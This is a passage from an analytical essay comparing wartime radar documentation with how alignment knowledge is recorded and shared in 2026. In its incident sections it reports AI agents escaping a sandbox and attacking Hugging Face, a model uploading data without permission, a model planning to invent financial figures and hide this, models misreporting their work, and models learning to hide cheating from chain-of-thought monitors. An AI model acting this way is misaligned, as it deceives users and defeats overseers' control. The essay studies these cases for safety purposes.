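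This audit's text and table are inconsistent on independent verification. Navaie wrote that it scored near zero in every group of papers, but the table gives averages of 0.75 for RLHF, 0 for red-teaming, and 1 each for interpretability and robustness. A score of 1 means that the team checked its own work thoroughly but nobody outside did, so Navaie may still be right that outside checks were scarce. The scores also show that several teams seriously checked their own work. The scorers looked only at each paper and its linked material, so they did not count the many other companies that have since trained models with RLHF, which is a substantial practical test of the 2017 paper.

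### Failed experiments

Judging by Navaie's small samples, readers of published papers learn little about failed experiments. One exception came in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted negative results on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. When the team used them to detect harmful requests, they did worse than a much simpler classifier, and the team cut back its research on them. A group planning the same project could save months by reading the post, which is the benefit Bush had hoped for from the wartime records.

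Anthropic's interpretability team posts short notes on preliminary experiments and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a laboratory meeting. These notes take far less time to write than a paper.

Both examples come from interpretability, where researchers publish more freely than they do about training large models. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many failed experiments are recorded only in internal files.

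### What companies keep secret

Some of the missing knowledge has already been written down. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI and review its system for monitoring AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff, but had to use OpenAI's computers, which never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the two groups could not reveal on their own what it had removed.

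Later agreements allow more. In November OpenAI signed up four outside assessors, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms that one of them, Apollo Research, announced. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for their conclusions, but it cannot ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

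The terms are stricter about conversations. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees, such as why a team distrusts a certain test, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule may keep mistaken remarks out of the reports, but it also makes it hard to record the kind of casual knowledge that Sternhell and Thorndike collected.

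Navaie proposed a way to publish more of what is now secret. Under a "disclosure ladder", researchers would choose one of four levels for each piece of material:

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, tests, overall results and a summary of uncertainties |
| L1, public with redactions | The same kinds of material without details that could help someone misuse a model |
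| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, only to approved outsiders who want to replicate or attack the result |
| L3, delayed release | A notice that the material exists and why it is secret, with the material itself to follow when the risk is lower |

Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies publish trial plans and side effects but keep their manufacturing methods secret. For each restriction, a committee would describe who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do and whether milder measures would be enough. It would also set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. The members would sign a public record, and outsiders could appeal.

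The burden would depend on how people use a claim. Someone exploring an early idea would mainly have to label it as conjecture, note uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A company using a result to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles. Navaie also suggested that organisations funding safety research spend 5 to 10 per cent of that money trying to refute prominent claims.

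Nobody has yet tested whether these rules would improve research, and Navaie calls for trials before anyone adopts them widely. The rules would also work best for things that already exist as files, such as test results. A committee deciding when to release those results cannot also release an engineer's unwritten reasons for distrusting them.

### The Hugging Face reports

Companies quickly wrote down some of their practice in 2026, once they had a strong reason to. In July, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR published its own, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

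OpenAI's report describes the test environment, then warning signs from May and early July, then the attack. It separates the roles of the two models involved, explains how staff noticed and responded, draws lessons for security and alignment, and ends with a plan of action and a list of key events. One lesson is that persistence makes a model more useful but can also make misaligned behaviour worse. Another is that messages between agents create risks but are not a problem in themselves.

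METR concentrated on what the agents did and why. It found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. People had to interpret a great many messages to reach this conclusion, and a newcomer can learn from this that investigators have to explain an agent's behaviour as well as record it.

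In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a web page with entries from July to September, OpenAI explains that it first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and later came to see the cause as models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Had OpenAI published only in July, readers might have learned more about computer security than about alignment.

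On 16 September OpenAI published reports of six smaller incidents of unexpected behaviour and a framework for disclosing more, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one case a model uploaded research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. In another, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial figures and hide this from the user. Under the framework, an incident can qualify for disclosure even if it did no harm and is not part of a wider pattern. Readers can learn from the six cases what to look for, but OpenAI noted that they do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

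### Writing safety rules for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Dangerous industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, extends the idea from deployment to training. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are too complicated for arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

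The document covers technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists many of its recommendations, which apply only to reinforcement learning. Among them are:

- clean the training tasks, with both AI agents and people checking for ways to cheat;
- adjust the automated graders, the programs that score a model's work, so that they penalise cheating;
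- measure whether the model recognises tests, and set a level at which this stops the run;
- attack the isolated training environment with partly trained versions of the model, and fix the gaps they find;
- keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can edit afterwards;
- alert a person on call when a monitor detects dangerous behaviour, and pause the run automatically.

OpenAI also recommended hiding the model's chain of thought from automated graders. If a grader lowers a model's score for writing that it will cheat on a task, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat without writing about it. People monitoring the chain of thought would then miss the cheating, and the training scores would look fine. Like the need for short leads on the laser that Collins studied, the rule can be stated in one sentence, but a developer who did not know it might never work out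 why the monitoring had failed.

By 18 November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model can move from research to employee use and another before its public release. It also sets a rule that the company should train its leading models without live internet access.

These documents appeared within a few months of the attack, which suggests that staff could have written some of them earlier. The rule about graders, for example, is based on an earlier finding. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had shown in a 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, that a model penalised for what it writes in its chain of thought can learn to hide its intentions and go on cheating. Other rules were new, because OpenAI restructured its research systems after the attack and nobody could have described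 the new arrangement before July. Outsiders cannot always tell which rules record older knowledge and which record practices the company had only just adopted.

Legal duties can have a similar effect. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union. People wrote more when they had more to gain from it, as the economists of codification would expect. But this is indirect evidence that knowledge goes unwritten for lack of time. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had described what they had meant to write up and why they had not.

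### Decisions about training runs

Some decisions may be hard to explain even for people with the time and permission to explain them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. OpenAI gave the reason that monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the growing risks, but another company could not work out from the announcement how long its own pause should last.

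In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

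Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also worse than GPT-6 Astra in some respects, including leaving obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI may have had good reason to release it, since its faults may have been milder or the company's safeguards stronger. Readers of both accounts know which faults worried OpenAI but could not predict its decision on a third model. The company may have a secret numerical limit, or its staff may have weighed the results together in a way they would find hard to put into words.

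### Judging results and research taste

Researchers' accounts of judging a result tend to describe the conclusion more fully than the reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw the first results that convinced them they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He describes how they stayed in the office thinking about machines smarter than themselves, but he does not explain in that passage how they ruled out a fluke or an error. The result was about what models could do, not about alignment, so it is at best a parallel.

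Several researchers have tried to describe such judgement directly, usually calling it "research taste", the ability to choose good problems and tell promising results from misleading ones. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a set of exercises for it in 2021. In one, a student lists research ideas and asks a mentor to score each from 1 to 10, and can then discuss any surprising scores. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote a series of essays in 2025 on how he does research. He advises newcomers to try hard to disprove their own results, and treats taste partly as an intuition that people train through feedback. Feedback on a small experiment may take an hour, but a researcher may wait months to find out whether a whole project was a good idea.

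These essays teach habits a newcomer can use at once, such as looking for a dull explanation before believing an exciting one. The exercises also show where the authors think written advice is not enough. Olah's student needs a mentor to score ideas, and the mentor may not be able to say exactly why an idea gets 3 out of 10.

In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, Zhang (2026) tried to write down social science research practice as instructions for AI agents. The system has 26 sets of instructions and 53 quality checks, and covers the work from first idea to submission. Zhang argues that every stage of research includes some routine work that people can delegate and some work that they cannot, because it needs tacit knowledge of the field. Zhang offers this argument as a framework and did not test it. If alignment research is similar, people could learn part of every stage from better manuals,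 but no stage in full.

Almost all the evidence on taste and judgement in alignment is testimony from researchers at a few organisations, most of them successful and willing to write in public. They may misremember how they decided, or leave out what seems obvious to them. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community in 2024, but by Navaie's account they observed its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. To learn how a team decides that a result is real, someone would have to follow several teams trying to reproduce the same experiment, as Collins did with the laser builders, and see which of them needed to consult the people who had done it first.

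## Which conditions of 1945 alignment lacks

The companies that train the leading AI models expect to keep their staff, files and projects. In this respect they are more like Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1945 than like the Radiation Laboratory.

The table compares the conditions that helped the Radiation Laboratory's authors with conditions in alignment. The people who reported the facts about alignment were not comparing it with 1945, so the comparison is inferred from what they wrote.

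| Condition | Radiation Laboratory, 1945 and 1946 | Alignment, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate and money | A presidential order to record wartime work, and $500,000 from OSRD | New laws require some safety documents, and companies decide what else to write |
| Full-time authors | About 250 staff stayed on as authors and editors | Company researchers write up their own experiments, and non-profits have written textbooks |
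| Stopping point | Japan surrendered and the laboratory closed | Research continues, with short pauses in some training |
| Pooled material | British documents, and engineers from other organisations in the building | Two companies shared test results in 2025 |
| Review by a rival | Bell's engineers read manuscripts | The same two companies tested each other's models |
| Clearance | One committee approved the outlines, then the manuscripts | Each company applies its own rules |
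| Ownership | Ten-year copyright, with royalties to the Treasury | Much work is free to read, and companies own the rest |
| Theory | Maxwell's equations and a theory of noise | No general theory predicts how a trained model will behave |

### Time to write

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) wrote in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that companies do a significant share of alignment evaluation internally and publish it late or never, which they thought limited the exchange of ideas and allowed blind spots to develop. Their team had made it a top priority to help the field mature and settle on good practice. That is a mandate of a kind, but the team also had to test models, whereas Ridenour's writers in 1946 only had to finish their books.

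The training pauses of 2026 might have freed some people to write. During OpenAI's pause in August, staff ran smaller experiments and tested safeguards, and it is unclear whether anyone also wrote up older work. OpenAI published six incident reports and its document on safety cases over the next six weeks, but the Hugging Face attack had given it a reason to publish them even without a pause.

The pause at OpenAI also differed from the end of the war because its researchers expected training to resume, so their most urgent job was to fix whatever had stopped it. The radar engineers' projects had ended for good. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for the ability to control the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Even a longer slowdown would probably produce little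 teaching material unless somebody had the job of writing it.

The naval analysts' experience suggests that alignment researchers could write down what they know while the field's work continues. The analysts' group kept working after 1945 and still put together three books, because it expected to lose most of its members. AI companies lose experienced researchers too. A manager who knows that someone is leaving could ask them to spend a few months writing first, although the company may be less willing to publish the result if that person is joining a competitor.

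### The joint evaluation of 2025

Alignment came closest to an equivalent of Bell's review of the Series in June and early July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal alignment tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models so the tests could run. They shared their results with each other before publishing them on 27 August, to catch misunderstandings about how to use the models.

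Anthropic's most labour-intensive test used an AI auditor. The researchers wrote about 250 starting prompts, which a version of Claude used to make up situations and hold long conversations with the model under test. Another copy of Claude scored the model's behaviour, and the researchers also read summaries and transcripts. They warned readers to ignore the absolute scores and look only for clear differences between models, because the choice of prompts was fairly arbitrary.

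Another team could build a similar auditor from this description, so the exchange did produce some teachable method. Anthropic was also releasing test materials, including SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one.

The two reports also describe mistakes an outsider could easily make with an unfamiliar model. Anthropic's software did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning between turns of a conversation, which could have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage because they were designed to reason at every turn. Claude models succeeded at subtle sabotage in SHADE-Arena much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how well each model could work with Anthropic's software.

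OpenAI (2025) reports similar difficulties. Some of its test prompts came from attacks on OpenAI's own models, so replaying them on Claude was not a fair comparison. In one test of resistance to manipulation, Claude matched OpenAI's o3 only after the researchers allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes. Corson's 1941 trials also needed people who understood both radar sets.

The parallel with Bell is only partial. Bell's engineers corrected a text, whereas OpenAI tested Anthropic's models, and Anthropic learned about its own testing methods as a by-product. A closer equivalent would be for OpenAI's researchers to read a draft of Anthropic's guide to building an auditor and say where a newcomer would go wrong.

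The companies also differed on how much work the exchange took. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and wanted more shared software and standards. Bowman and colleagues thought close coordination took a lot of organising and expected it to remain a small part of their safety testing. They thought releasing test materials for anyone to use was more practical.

Wartime laboratories had been working together for years before anyone asked them to help with a book. Compton recalled in Henney that in early 1943 an American radar committee, which had a British counterpart, worked through an imaginary campaign that began with a landing in North Africa and ended with armies moving up through Italy. At each step the members asked whether suitable radar existed and, if not, what should be built. They could plan like this because everyone involved was supplying the same war, whereas Anthropic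 and OpenAI compete for customers and researchers.

### Shared reports and outside evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities. Newcomers can learn from them what the members agree is good practice. But a text that several competitors must approve is likely to leave out what only one of them has learned.

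The International AI Safety Report has backing closer to what the Series had. Governments commissioned it, and the British government provided a secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led about a hundred experts in writing the first full edition, which appeared in January 2025. They summarized the evidence for policymakers, relying mainly on published research. Even an author with a public mandate and paid support could therefore explain a company's unpublished methods only if the company chose to share them.

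Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see much more. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit them, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets six people work there for four months. Such evaluators are a little like Bowden, who came from a British organisation and made sure the Series covered British work. But Bowden was helping to produce a textbook, while evaluators must judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. They may report a flaw in a monitoring system in useful detail without explaining how to design a good one.

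Proposals for compulsory testing have the same limitation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for qualified outsiders to test models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for risks from automated AI research. He based the proposal on American aircraft inspection. Aircraft inspectors can rely on a large body of written engineering, much of it by people who were not inspectors.

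Evaluators could pass on methods in person. Someone who had studied monitoring at two companies would know which practices both had found necessary. Confidentiality may prevent an evaluator from discussing one company's system with another, though an agreement could let evaluators share general lessons without identifying the source.

### Permission and ownership

OSRD could publish the Series because the government had paid for the research and decided what stayed secret. An alignment textbook drawing on three companies' work would need permission from all three, and each could withdraw its chapter before publication.

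Companies could agree on common rules, such as Navaie's proposed disclosure ladder. Navaie treats their adoption as a coordination problem, because the first company to accept stricter rules may fall behind its rivals. In 1945 an individual laboratory did not have to decide whether openness would lose it business.

Public money supports some alignment research, and the British government's Inspect software is free. A government could also pay company researchers to write for the public, but the companies would still have to release the material.

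### Theory and the number of tests

Without a good theory, researchers need many more tests to support a general claim. Designers of commercial aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie uses this target only as an analogy. Alignment researchers lack the records of past failures, the well-defined list of possible faults and the stable systems needed to calculate such a failure rate.

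Some of the scores from Anthropic's auditor came from about 1,250 conversations, too few to show that a harmful behaviour is very rare. If a behaviour never appeared in 1,250 independent conversations, the researchers could be fairly confident that its true rate was below one in 400, but not that it was below one in 10,000. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)^1250, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.24 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without a single case.

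Even then, the result would apply only to conversations like those tested. A user might ask for something the auditor never tried, and a model that recognised the test might behave differently in ordinary use. Marcuvitz's measurements of a few metal posts supported a formula that engineers could use for many others. Alignment researchers seldom have a formula for extending their results to untested cases.

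### Where alignment is better placed

Alignment researchers publish much of their work as they do it, so a reader can find a mistake in time to correct the research. Wartime radar work stayed secret until the war ended. By the time the *Waveguide Handbook* came out in 1951, most of the engineers who might have used it in the war had moved on to other jobs.

Students of alignment can also practise on real models and rerun many published tests at little cost. An engineer outside the radar programme in 1944 had no radar equipment and was not allowed to read about it. But the government eventually released most of the laboratory's techniques together, and AI companies have no obligation to do the same with their unpublished work.

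### Whether a textbook would be premature

Alignment research changes so quickly that a textbook might be out of date before it appeared. When Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint tests, both already had newer models, and the scores were soon mostly of historical interest. The advice on testing lasted longer. Testers still need to check that the software preserves a model's reasoning, and to show surprising results to the people who built the model. Sternhell and Thorndike likewise expected methods of evaluation to outlast findings about submarines.

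Methods become outdated too. OpenAI rebuilt part of its research system after the Hugging Face attack, and a manual for the old system would have needed rewriting. An online handbook is far easier to revise than McGraw-Hill's printed volumes were, if somebody has the time. Rapid change is a better reason to write short, dated documents than to write nothing.

A textbook could also entrench a young field's mistakes. Bowman and colleagues described the science of alignment evaluations as "new and far from mature". Students tend to trust textbooks, and Bissell's work on control engineering shows how quickly textbook authors drop the arguments behind an accepted method. If every new researcher learned the same flawed test for deception, they might all miss the same kind of deceptive model.

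But authors can write honestly about immature subjects. Torrey and Whitmer explained how to make crystals that nobody could design from theory. Marcuvitz stated the conditions under which each formula held. Morse and Kimball printed the analysts' mistaken estimate of submarine losses and explained where it had gone wrong. Researchers at AI companies already teach provisional methods to new colleagues, so errors can become entrenched even if nobody writes a textbook, and outsiders are then less likely to notice them.

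Some details are too dangerous or too valuable to publish. Amodei wrote that AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". The Series editors faced this problem with HARP and left the material out, while publishing a great deal about ordinary radar. Bowman and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They reported that GPT-4.1 had explained how to turn anthrax into a weapon, but they removed every step of the instructions from the conversation they published.

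Sometimes the method itself is sensitive, since a clear account of how a monitoring system catches a misbehaving model might help someone evade the system. Published tests also lose value, because a developer may train a model on text that includes a test, and the model may then do well on it without being any safer. Radar formulas did not have this problem, since a waveguide behaves the same whether or not its formula is in print. A textbook could explain how to design safety tests and leave the current ones out.

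Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. A company may have spent heavily to learn which training method works, and that knowledge may improve its products as well as their safety. Bell gave up some of its advantage when its engineers corrected the Series, but the government was publishing the books anyway. An AI company that keeps its methods secret can be confident that nobody else will publish most of them soon.

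### AI agents as researchers

Teaching people to do alignment research might seem a waste of effort if AI agents could soon do it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how far agents could get with research questions that had no ready-made score. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work.

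One question, which was close to alignment, concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute had worked on it. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and rented processors for experiments.

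The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and wrote complete papers. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but gave up on them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that none worked, and concluded that no method using the model's internal activity would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

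Written criticism did not help the agents much. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. The agents had enough information to see that their approach was failing, but did not start again. This looks like a lack of the research taste that Olah and Nanda try to teach, though Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether to call it poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a failure to let go of an early idea.

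The experiment covered only two papers. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same faults. By November both companies had released newer models, which might do better, so this mid-2026 result is a poor guide to what agents will lack in a year or two.

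Agents could still be useful as record-keepers. The two agents logged their research, including the ideas they abandoned, and the team released the records for the paper that had since become public. Bush had wanted scientists to leave this kind of record of failures, but few people have time to. Someone would still need to pick out the failures worth knowing about for readers.

### Unwritten rules in software

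Programmers have run into a simpler version of the same problem. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents working on specialised software. The test agent solved 19.1 per cent of the tasks on its first attempt. When the researchers gave it all the existing code a correct answer depended on, its success rate rose by about a fifth, to roughly 23 per cent. Written summaries of what that code did added very little.

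In one failed task, the agent had to set up a document search system. The project wrapped every search query in a standard template, and the queries would match the documents properly only if the documents were also wrapped before indexing. This requirement did not appear in any comment or manual. The agent's program ran without an error but failed every test, and the agent showed no sign of knowing that anything was missing. The scientists who copied the TEA laser with leads that were too long were in much the same position.

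Jiang and colleagues had the agent learn by practising. They removed the contents of existing functions, asked the agent to rewrite them, and compared the results with the originals. The agent wrote a note about each difference it could explain, and the system showed the note to any agent that later worked on the same part of the code. This method beat the best alternative they tested by about 17 per cent in relative terms.

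Most of the knowledge that the paper calls tacit is relational in Collins's terms. For example, a programmer could have written down the rule about templates in a sentence. The method also needs a correct original to compare with, so it is promising for the unwritten rules of a company's training software. It is much less promising for deciding whether a surprising result is real, because nobody has the right answer to check against.

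Where no such comparison exists, an agent has to ask a person. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) complained that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth and "the model has no way to ask". Some teams therefore set their agents to stop when information was missing. A developer could then find the colleague who knew and write the answer into the agent's instructions, where the next person could also read it.

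Agents may give people a new reason to write down what they know. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) recommended adding documentation partly to "educate future agents" that would work on the code. According to the economists of codification, writing is more worthwhile when it has more readers, and a company can have thousands of agents read the same page. But the company can keep that page internal, so outsiders may gain nothing from it.

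AI systems might also produce results that nobody can teach. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture about polynomials, which someone found in July with an AI model. A short calculation confirms the counterexample, but the mathematician Terence Tao had to write his own explanation of why it works. Tao has observed that people who obtain proofs this way often cannot answer questions or give talks about them. As a result, there are fewer seminars and collaborations, and fewer newcomers enter the field.

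Chuma and colleagues' diagnosis calls for some caution because they promote their own computer memory system as part of the remedy. But they also cite studies by others in which people lost or failed to gain skill. In one, experienced doctors who had routinely used AI for several months found fewer growths in bowel examinations when they worked without it. In another, programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well. Alignment researchers who hand their experiments to agents may likewise get less practice at judging when to distrust a result, a skill they would need to check the agents' work.
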